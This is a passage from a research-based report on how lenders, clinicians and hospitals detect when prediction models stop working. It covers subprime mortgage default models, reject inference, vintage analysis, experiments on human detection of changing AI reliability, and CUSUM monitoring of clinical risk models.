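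The researchers also checked whether such a model would have failed anyway. They fitted one to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly rare. Its predictions were off by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance.

### The same file, a higher risk

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, and 15 of them would default if they got a loan. In 1999, a loan officer talks to all of them and refuses 20, including ten of the 15. Five of her 80 loans default, so a model fitted to those loans estimates the risk for such a file at about 6%. A few years later, the lender stops interviewing applicants and approves all 100. Now 15% default, even though the applicants and their files are the same as before.

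This is concept shift, because the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio now carry a higher risk. If the model had included the officer's impressions, the same change would have been covariate shift, since borrowers who had made a bad impression would have become more common. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which variables the model includes. A reviewer who opened one of these files in 2005 would have found nothing wrong with it, because the missing information had never been in the file.

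The old model was accurate partly because people reviewed each application and turned some down. Their reviews affected the default rates the model learned but were not among its inputs. An organisation that cuts back on human review because a model has a good record can therefore cause a distribution shift.

People inside the lenders presumably knew they had stopped asking certain questions, so they could have suspected trouble without seeing any defaults. But they couldn't have learned from the files how much the change mattered.

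### House prices and other explanations

Falling house prices are a rival explanation for the defaults. Rajan and colleagues gave their yearly refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known in advance. This cut the error from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. House prices therefore explain roughly half of the error in those two years, but little of the error for loans from 2001 to 2004, most of which turned two while prices were still rising.

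Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main cause. Their database covers between 37% and 70% of the American mortgage market and includes many kinds of loans made between 2004 and 2016. A model fitted to 2006 loans underestimated defaults on 2007 home-purchase loans by 37% and on refinancing loans by 52%. Even when the model was given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates, the errors were 12% and 32%. Models also failed after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. A model fitted to 2009 loans, also given the actual later economic figures, overestimated defaults on 2015 home-purchase loans by 42%.

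Kiefer and Mayock suggest a broader cause, that the link between what a lender records and what later happens to a borrower's finances changes with the economy. In 2007, borrowers who put no money down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers with loan-to-value ratios below 60%. In 2016, the difference was less than one point.

Their data begin in 2004, so they can't account for the errors of 2001 to 2003. The loss of soft information remains a plausible explanation for those errors. Both studies found that the meaning of a loan file changed, but they give different reasons.

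### Waiting two years for an answer

Lenders learn about such a change slowly. A lender that counted defaults over 24 months had to wait until the end of 2006 for complete records on all the 2004 loans in the table, which defaulted more than twice as often as predicted. By then, lenders had made another 1.4 million of the loans in the researchers' sample. In November 2007, after lenders had made every loan in the table, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%.

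Even Rajan and colleagues had incomplete records, because their data ended in May 2008. For loans made after May 2006, they could count only defaults up to that point, so the 33.2% for 2006 is probably too low.

As with the surgical patients, the delay in learning outcomes narrows the gap between how soon one officer and a whole lender can detect an error. If every loan is treated as having the average predicted risk, the same 20-to-1 calculation requires about 76 outcomes to detect the error in the 2004 predictions. An officer who made 20 loans a month would make that many in under four months, but she would then have to wait two years for the last results, as would her employer. To detect the smaller error of 2001, she would need about 430 loans, or almost two years of lending before the two-year wait. In practice, an officer whose employer has sold the loans may never learn whether they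 defaulted.

Counting early missed payments instead of defaults shortens the wait, but a concept shift may also have changed how well they predict default.

### The applicants who never get a loan

The other obstacle is selective labels. If 1,000 people apply and a lender approves 700, it never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid. Hospital treatment can change the outcome a model predicted, but a refused loan has no outcome to observe. Suppose 35 of the 700 borrowers default, a rate of 5%. If the lender had approved all 1,000 applicants, the rate could have been anywhere from 3.5%, if all 300 would have repaid, to 33.5%, if none would have.

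A lender eventually sees the losses when approved borrowers become riskier, but it has no repayment data to show when refused applicants become safer. A model that has become too strict can therefore stay that way indefinitely.

Reject inference is the practice of estimating outcomes for refused applicants, usually to fit a better model. The simplest method is augmentation. Suppose 100 applicants have similar records, the lender approves 50 and five of those default. Augmentation counts each approved applicant twice, which gives an estimate of ten defaults among the 100. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that this assumes the probability of default does not depend on whether the lender accepted the application. If an officer refused the other 50 for good reasons that she didn't record, they would have defaulted more often than the approved applicants,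 and the estimate is too low. Augmentation is therefore least reliable where officers make good use of information they don't record.

A method from the economist James Heckman relaxes this assumption. It estimates approval and default with two linked equations and allows unrecorded facts to affect both, but the standard version assumes their effects follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. The method also works poorly unless the lender knows of something that affected approval but not the risk of default, such as which officer happened to handle the application.

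Other methods estimate the missing outcomes one applicant at a time. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a simple model scores the refused applicants, and the method labels only those with very high or very low scores, adding more presumed defaulters than repayers. The main model then learns from these labels and the real outcomes. But the labels come from a model fitted to approved applicants, so they can't show that refused applicants have changed in some unrecorded way.

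According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), a real test of any such method requires actual outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants. A lender can get these by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. It will probably lose money on them, which helps explain why researchers keep looking for ways to estimate the outcomes instead. Some lenders can buy credit-bureau records that show how rejected applicants handled other loans, but those loans may have had different terms.

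### Comparing loans at the same age

Lenders call the loans made in one month, quarter or year a vintage. Vintage analysis compares vintages at the same age, for example by the share of each that had defaulted after six months.

Age matters because new loans have had little time to go wrong. Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans in January 2024 and 4,000 in July 2025. By the end of 2025, 10% of the older loans and 2% of the newer ones have defaulted, so the rate for the whole portfolio is 3.6%. But when the older loans were six months old, only 1% of them had defaulted. The newer loans are defaulting at twice that rate, which is unlikely to be chance with this many loans. The portfolio rate hides the change because the lender has grown so fast that most of its loans are new.

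Kiefer and Mayock's data show the same kind of change across the whole market. Of the home-purchase loans made in 2004, 3.5% defaulted within 24 months, usually because the borrower was at least 90 days behind. The rate was 11.8% for loans made in 2007 and 1.4% for loans made in 2015.

A vintage's default rate can change because the lender approved different people, so the lender also has to compare each vintage's rate with what the model predicted for it. In the table of subprime loans, this comparison shows the problem in the first vintage, but a lender looking only at default rates would not have seen it until the 2004 vintage.

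### A machine-learning lender after 2021

More flexible models aren't necessarily more accurate under distribution shift. Kiefer and Mayock also tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it usually predicted later defaults less accurately than logistic regression.

Upstart, an American company whose models assess loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, has published results by vintage. Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to the US securities regulator, says that its model for personal loans uses over 2,500 variables and was trained on nearly 82 million repayment events. Yet all 13 quarterly vintages of its core personal loans from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2024 were on course to miss the return the company had targeted when the loans were made. The vintages from 2018 to 2020 were on course to meet or beat their targets, and those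 from the second quarter of 2024 onwards were on course to meet them.

Upstart attributes the recovery to more cautious lending and a steadier economy. It doesn't say how much of the earlier shortfall came from a change in what its inputs meant, and returns depend on more than defaults. But its response suggests that calibration was a large part of the problem. In 2023 it introduced an index that estimates how much the economy is adding to losses on its loans. In that year's letter to shareholders, Upstart said it had begun to work as intensely on calibration as on the model's accuracy in separating good borrowers from bad, which it considers its long-standing strength.

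The newer loans have done better. In its letter for 2025, Upstart reports that its last eight quarterly vintages before the fourth quarter returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US government bonds. But beating government bonds is easier than meeting the company's own targets, and two of those eight vintages were among the 13 it had expected to fall short.

The case provides little evidence about whether reviewers notice a shift, because there were few reviewers. In 2024, software handled 91% of the loans from application to approval with no one at the company involved. Comparing vintages revealed the problem but didn't fix it alone, since loans made up to a year after the company introduced its index were still expected to underperform.

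### What loan officers' discretion adds

The best evidence that more human judgment would not have helped comes from one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender sent each application at random to the machine or to a human underwriter, according to *Rise of the Machines*, a set of slides on the experiment. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Human vs. Machine*, a preliminary draft based on 140,000 loans, found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. The gap was wider for more complex loans, where one might expect human judgment to help most.

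That experiment compared people with a machine, but in case-by-case review a person works with one. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use a credit-scoring firm's recommendations. A randomly chosen half got a slider for adjusting the recommendation. According to the slides on car loans, discretion improved somewhat on the machine. But *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, notes that the other companies could also depart from the recommendation, so the slider may have worked mainly as a reminder to think.

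Reminding loan officers to question an AI model's recommendations may be worthwhile. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do so.

Discretion probably helps most when the officer knows something the model doesn't and has a reason to use it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines small-business loans on which officers made the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Both findings fit the history of subprime mortgages, when lenders who planned to sell their loans had little reason to find out more about the borrowers.

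These studies measure whether officers make better loans on average. As in Allegheny County, officers could do that without realising that a model has got worse.

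## Experiments on whether people notice that the odds have changed

Loan officers and doctors often lack the outcomes they would need to see that a model has got worse. In an experiment, researchers can give people those outcomes immediately, along with every relevant probability, and see how well they use them. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, the simplest of which use coloured balls instead of a model.

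### Balls from a bin that may change

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed people series of ten balls, one ball at a time. A computer drew each ball from either a red bin, which held mostly red balls, or a blue bin, which held mostly blue ones. Each series began with the red bin, and before every draw the computer might switch permanently to the blue bin. In the first of three studies, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated after each ball how likely it was that the switch had happened. They earned more for accurate estimates, and at the end of each series they learned whether and when the computer had switched.

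Throughout each series, the screen showed the mix of colours in the bins (60/40, 75/25 or 90/10) and the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%).

These numbers make an enormous difference to the right answer. Suppose the first two balls are blue, the bins are 90/10 and the chance of a switch is 20%. This could have happened in three ways:

- with no switch: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064
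- with a switch before the first ball: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162
- with a switch before the second ball: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0144

The two cases with a switch have a combined probability of 0.1764, out of a total of 0.1828, so the probability of a switch is 96%. With 60/40 bins and a 2% chance of a switch, the probability of a switch after the same two blue balls is only 7%.

People moved their estimates in the right direction, but too little. After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by about 8 percentage points, when it should have risen by about 16. On average, people under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of bins and switching rates.

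In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and found out immediately whether they were right. This time they over-reacted on average, changing their predictions 42% more often than an ideal predictor would. But the results varied widely between conditions. With 90/10 bins and frequent switches, people first predicted blue when the chance of a switch, given the evidence, averaged 90%. With 60/40 bins and rare switches, they did so when it averaged only 11%. An ideal predictor would first predict blue once that chance passed 50% in both conditions.

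Neither figure measures only misjudgment. With 90/10 bins and a 20% chance of a switch, a single blue ball can raise the correct probability of a switch from 20% to 69%, so even an ideal predictor would often go well past 50%. Some of the early blue predictions may also have been guesses, because 40% of the balls in a 60/40 red bin are blue.

The second study is more convincing. Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the right answer after six balls was always between about 40% and 60%. The 32 students still tended to estimate too high when the bins were similar and switches rare, and too low when the bins were very different and switches common. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between conditions fitted this pattern.

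Massey and Wu call the cause system neglect. People react mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them, which here means the mix of colours and the chance of a switch. Someone who always infers a 60% chance of a switch from two blue balls will estimate far too high a chance in one setting and far too low a chance in another. Massey and Wu build on earlier work with coins by Griffin and Tversky. Suppose a coin lands either heads 70% of the time or tails 70% of the time. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60, although the first result favours heads by about 13 to 1 and the second by about 30 to 1.

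The doctor with four surgical patients a month has a noisy signal, because one complication favours a doubled risk by only 2 to 1. Model failures are also presumably rare. People are relatively more prone to over-react when signals are noisy and changes are rare, so system neglect doesn't imply that reviewers are always too slow. After a bad run of patients, the doctor might well blame a model that still works.

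### When an AI system gets worse partway through

More recent experiments add an AI adviser. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyses one in which 100 people each made 30 chess decisions. For one group, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other group had the reverse.

The first group chose a good move in 70% of decisions 11 to 20, then in 21% of the next five and 33% of the last five. Immediately after the change, they did about as well as the AI alone. Their choices before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so the advice caused the decline. Among the 48 people whose earlier performance Liu considered good enough to serve as a baseline, only 8% regained at least 90% of that performance in the last five decisions.

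This change was so large that, by the 20-to-1 calculation used for the surgical patients, an ideal observer who learned whether each piece of advice was right would need only about four decisions to detect it. People had partly adapted after ten decisions.

The best evidence that people can notice such a decline comes from *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). In the experiment, 131 people sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated ones, first alone and then, on another day, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for 72 images. It then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

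Participants reported less trust and more distrust by the end of the bad phase. Over the whole session, they accepted 86% of the correct advice but only 45% of the wrong advice. They could assess each image themselves, much as the Allegheny screeners could assess each family.

Noticing the decline didn't stop it from affecting their answers. Peters and Scharlau measured performance by d′, which shows how well a person tells two categories apart (0 is guessing). Their participants' d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 in the bad phase and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. The same people had scored 0.95 without advice, so they did better even in the bad phase than they had alone, though practice may explain some of that. Trust did not clearly recover in the last 72 images, so people seem to have noticed the advice getting worse but not its later improvement.

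*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways people can fail to adjust to feedback about an AI. Their stated opinion of it may not change, may change too little, or may change while they go on relying on the AI as before. A hospital that surveys its doctors' trust in a model could therefore find that their stated trust has adjusted to feedback even though their reliance on the model hasn't.

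Peters and Scharlau also told about half the participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This warning did not improve their overall performance. It reduced the benefit of correct advice and at most slightly reduced the harm from wrong advice.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Experiments with clinicians tend to mix a few wrong recommendations in with good ones, instead of making the AI worse over time. They can still show whether professional knowledge protects people from a wrong output.

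Expertise seems to help. Liu also reanalyses a study of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, who made 24 judgments each. In the five cases where the AI's advice was misleading, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. In a similar study, people without special training judged works of art, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough. The original dermatology study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that participants relied slightly less on incorrect advice than on correct advice.

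Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training.

Clinicians can also sense that a recommendation is wrong. In a pilot study mostly of nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants gave incorrect recommendations much lower trust ratings than correct ones before seeing the right answer. But how their trust changed over 21 cases depended on which cases they saw, declining in one series and staying fairly stable in the other. A clinician's opinion of a model may likewise depend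 on which patients they happen to see that month.

Explanations may do little to help people spot a failing model. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnieEurope, reports that clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own, but only 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested distribution shift directly, with large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks. People's results with AI assistance differed clearly between cases like the model's original data and cases unlike them. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but they improved decisions little and may have reinforced people's biases.

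### What people learn from outcomes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much outcome feedback matters. Participants answered difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded people in the fifth.

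When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so they hadn't learned to distrust a chatbot that had given them four wrong arguments in a row.

The image-sorters did better, probably because they could often see for themselves that the advice was wrong. In a pilot test of Jones and colleagues' questions, students answered 47% correctly, no better than guessing. People who can't tell whether an answer is right can't use it to judge the adviser. A doctor reviewing a risk estimate is usually in much the same position as those students.

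However, feedback is not always enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, and the drug worked equally well for both groups.

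In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
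| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The physicians' own treatment decisions made the labels seem correct. In the first experiment, the average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. The first group recovered more often because more of them got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who would have recovered at about the same rate.

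That can't be the whole explanation, since in the second experiment about 21 of 30 patients would have recovered in each group. The physicians may have judged the drug by the number of treated patients who recovered, which would have averaged about 16 in the "highly sensitive" group and only about eight in the other. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also tended to rate it higher for that group, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

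Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and they may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI. The labels were also wrong from the start, so they didn't have to notice a change. Still, the physicians had the outcome feedback that real reviewers often lack, and most didn't use it to correct the labels.

In practice, treatment can make a failing model look better. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, and all of them get antibiotics. Fifty have sepsis, and 40 of those recover. The 50 without sepsis all recover too, for a total of 90. After a shift, only 15 of the next 100 flagged patients have sepsis. Twelve of those recover, as do the other 85 patients, for a total of 97. More flagged patients now recover, even though 85% of the alert's flags are wrong, up from 50%. A doctor who judges the alert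 by how flagged patients fare would become more confident in it.

### Why experience may not help

The first ball experiments used a new combination of bins and switching rates in each series, which may have made it hard for people to learn. To test this, Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 series with the same combination and told them after each one exactly when the computer had switched.

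Experience reduced system neglect only modestly. In the last four series, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the direction system neglect predicts. The students earned $11.05 on average. They would have earned $12.95 with perfect reasoning and $8.00 by answering 50% every time, so they earned about 60% of the possible gain over always answering 50%. Most of the improvement came with 90/10 bins, where the signals were clearest.

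Li and colleagues think much depends on whether the feedback is consistent. They worked out how strongly a student should have reacted to each ball to earn the most in one series, then applied the same reactions to the other series. In one example with 90/10 bins and rare switches, the best reactions for one series also did well on the others. In another example, with 75/25 bins and a 10% chance of a switch, the best reactions for one series earned 22 cents on that series, but their results on the others ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents.

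So people can learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. A doctor who dismisses a run of complications, and later learns that the model had failed, may decide to treat such runs as signs of failure in future, even though the next one may be chance. The students could correct themselves over 20 series, but a doctor might see a given model fail only once or twice in a career.

Professionals who use an AI system for years don't necessarily come to the same view of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used a system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. After five years, the radiologists still differed widely in how often they disagreed with the system. If they had all learned how reliable it was, their disagreement rates might have become more alike. But some may read harder scans or worry more about missing a blockage, so this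 is weak evidence that they hadn't learned.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

A change is easier to detect in the laboratory than in practice. People in the ball experiments know that a change may come, how likely it is and what it would look like, and they get feedback within minutes. In radiology, by contrast, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes the time and expertise needed to check an AI system's past results by hand as prohibitive. Radiologists often resist requests to verify results as they work, and many don't comply. The changes in the AI experiments were also very large. In the chess study, the share of wrong advice rose from 20% to 80% between one decision and the next, while the accuracy of a model in real use may fall by a few percentage points over a year.

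But experiments also leave out some of the information professionals normally rely on. A doctor may hear about a new scanner, for example, while a student watching coloured balls isn't told that somebody has replaced the bin. Vinas and colleagues note that physicians usually know a patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. They also suggest that doctors with research training might be more inclined to check an AI's classifications against how their patients recover.

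Doctors also talk to each other, while the participants in these experiments generally decided alone. Doctors who pooled their results could detect a shift sooner, but only if they reported every patient, including those who did well. In ordinary conversation, surgeons are more likely to mention last week's three complications than the 30 uneventful operations before them. Their colleagues would then hear about the complications but not the total number of patients, which people tend to underweight even when it is shown to them.

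## Monitoring a hospital's predictions as a whole

Unlike doctors' conversations, a hospital's records include uneventful cases as well as complications, so the hospital can compare all of a model's predictions with what happened to the patients. One common tool for this is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

### How a cumulative sum chart works

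A CUSUM adds up the same evidence as the doctor with four surgical patients a month, but its total can never fall below zero. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the rule as

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where Cₜ is the total after patient t and Wₜ is what that patient contributes. For a rise in risk from 10% to 20%, each patient contributes the same amount as in the doctor's tally, +0.69 with a complication and −0.12 without one. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a control limit that the hospital has chosen in advance.

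| Patient | Complication | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | No | −0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | No | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| 5 | No | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| 6 | Yes | +0.69 | 1.15 |
| 7 | No | −0.12 | 1.03 |
| 8 | Yes | +0.69 | 1.73 |

With a control limit of 5, it would take five more complications in a row to raise an alarm.

The floor at zero keeps a good year from masking a later problem. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe a simpler chart without this floor. For a patient with a 10% risk, it adds 0.9 if there is a complication and subtracts 0.1 if there isn't. Surgeons find it easy to read, because a total of 12 means 12 more complications than expected. But a long run of good results can push the total so low that a later bad run goes unnoticed. Cordier and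 colleagues suggest showing surgeons the simple chart and using a CUSUM to mark the periods when results really changed.

Unlike the doctor's tally, a CUSUM keeps starting again from zero because of the floor, so it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The control limit determines how often this happens. The table gives approximate averages for the hospital with 400 patients a month and the doctor with four, excluding the wait for outcomes.

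| Control limit | Hospital: time between false alarms | Hospital: time to detect a doubled risk | Doctor: time to detect a doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 weeks | 4 days | 13 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 7 days | 2 years |
| 7 | 8 years | 11 days | 3 years |

Raising the limit from 3 to 7 makes false alarms about 65 times rarer and delays the hospital's detection of the shift by only a week. The doctor could keep the limit at 3, because she has so few patients that a false alarm would occur only about once in 12 years. She would still need more than a year to detect the shift.

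Patients have different predicted risks, so hospitals often use a risk-adjusted CUSUM. To detect a doubling in the odds of a complication, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to a running total when a patient with predicted risk p has a complication, and subtracts ln(1 + p) when the patient doesn't. A complication adds 0.67 if the model predicted 2%, but only 0.36 if it predicted 40%. The total climbs when the model's predictions are too low, and a second chart can check whether they are too high.

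Hubig and colleagues tried CUSUMs on quality data from hospitals in Bavaria. German regulators compare hospitals' annual averages with national targets, so up to a year and a half can pass between a patient's treatment and any intervention. The 2017 data set off alarms on 34 of 261 charts. The researchers had aimed for a 5% chance of a false alarm on each chart, so they would expect about 13 alarms even if every hospital had performed normally. Finding out which of the 34 were real would require an investigation.

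Even a real alarm doesn't show what caused it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines a model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, there were signs that fewer patients were returning than the model predicted. This could mean that the model was becoming outdated or that the hospital was taking better care of its patients.

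The other model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. During its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged had the outcome. In February 2021 the rate abruptly fell to about one in 136, because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the kinds of patients it was originally used on, the rate was still about one in 22.

### When treatment changes the outcome

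Doctors use a hospital's risk model to prevent the outcomes it predicts, which makes its predictions hard to check. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. Doctors give them all a preventive drug that halves the risk, and 20 have the complication. The model now seems to predict twice the actual risk, and the 20 patients whom the drug protected look like false alarms. If the hospital lowers the model's estimate to 20% to match, doctors may stop giving the drug, and the complications will return. Davis and colleagues warn that updating a model on such data can remove useful signals.

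Treatment can also hide a real shift. If the risk without treatment doubles from 20% to 40% just as doctors start using the drug, and the drug halves that risk, 20% of patients will still have the complication, as the outdated model predicts.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, study how to monitor a model whose predictions alter the outcomes they predict, which they call performativity. Counting only the patients who didn't get the extra treatment can give misleading results if doctors change how often they treat.

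Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of a complication and another 1,000 a 5% risk, and is right about both groups. At first, doctors treat 200 of the high-risk patients, and 370 of the 1,800 untreated patients (21%) have the complication. Later, they trust the model more and treat 900 high-risk patients, and 90 of the 1,100 untreated patients (8%) have the complication. The rate has fallen by more than half, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. Among untreated patients, the rate is still 40% in the high-risk group and 5% in the low-risk group.

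Feng and colleagues therefore compare predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk. They prove that a hospital can make this comparison using only untreated patients if either of two assumptions holds.

The first assumption is conditional exchangeability. It requires that, among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treat would have been no more likely than the others to develop the complication without treatment. This is true if doctors decide whom to treat from the prediction alone. If they also consider recorded facts such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on those facts too.

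The second is time-constant selection bias, under which doctors may use unrecorded information as long as its effect on the results stays the same. For example, doctors might recognise and treat the sickest of the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, so that only 30% of the rest have the complication. If this gap is always 10 percentage points, a rise from 30% to 45% among untreated patients means the underlying risk for the whole group has also risen by 15 points. But if doctors got better at recognising the sickest patients while the risk was rising, the rate among untreated patients might not change at all. The hospital can't tell from the outcomes of untreated patients whether the gap has stayed the same.

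Case-by-case review can interfere with monitoring a hospital's predictions as a whole. In Allegheny County, screeners corrected wrong scores because they had information the model lacked. When doctors do the same, they treat many of the patients whose risk the model underestimates, so the hospital never learns what would have happened to those patients without that treatment.

Feng and colleagues also developed a new kind of CUSUM that doesn't require the hospital to decide in advance what size of change to look for. They call it score-based, after a statistical term unrelated to risk scores. A simple version works as follows.

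1. The hospital uses an early period, when it assumes the model was working, to estimate how often the outcome follows each level of predicted risk.
2. For each later untreated patient, it subtracts the expected probability from the actual outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. It also multiplies this difference by the predicted risk, to help reveal errors that are larger for high-risk patients.
3. It adds up these numbers from every possible starting date to the present, and keeps the largest total.
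4. It simulates many series of outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed. It then sets the control limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated series would have raised an alarm.

The limit is recalculated as patients arrive, so it allows for changes in which patients go untreated.

The researchers tested the chart in simulations in which doctors followed the model to different degrees. The true risk changed most among patients with the highest predictions. The more the doctors trusted the model, the longer the chart took to detect the change, because they treated most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. A rival method gives extra weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go untreated. At the highest level of trust, it never detected the change, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities, which a real hospital wouldn't know.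 Trust doesn't always delay detection, but these results suggest that doctors who rely heavily on a model can make its failures harder for the hospital to detect.

Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then simulated monitoring it from mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. During the pandemic, the mix of patients having surgery had changed, and the virus had affected many people's health. The hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart couldn't show which of these changes was responsible.

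The chart's performance in this test is hard to judge because nobody knows when the model began to fail. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they assumed conditional exchangeability, which they could not confirm. When they instead retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the chart raised no alarm and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still only slightly better than guessing.

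### Pooling overrides and reports

A hospital may wait months for outcomes, but it can count doctors' overrides on the same day. Suppose doctors normally override 5% of a model's recommendations, and the rate doubles to 10% after a shift. A doctor who sees four recommendations a month would go from about two overrides a year to about five, and might not notice. By the 20-to-1 calculation, a hospital with 400 recommendations a month would need about 145 of them, or 11 days' worth, to detect the change. Overrides might also increase because of new staff or a new policy, so someone has to examine the overridden cases.

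*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling evidence across different tasks. A hospital might use one language model for several tasks that depend on the same ability, such as summarising hospital stays, drafting notes from recorded conversations and writing instructions for patients going home. In the paper's imagined example, staff occasionally report missing information in each of these tasks, but too rarely for any one task to show a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input is too long, and shortening the input fixes all three tasks.

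Kellogg and colleagues call this capability-based monitoring. Their suggested measures include expert reviews of sampled outputs and how often staff accept or edit the model's text. They argue that the usual idea of distribution shift doesn't fit language models well, because developers didn't train them for one task on one group of patients. Pooling tasks helps most when they share a fault. If only one task gets worse, pooling could hide the problem. Kellogg and colleagues accept that some high-risk uses will still need separate monitoring.

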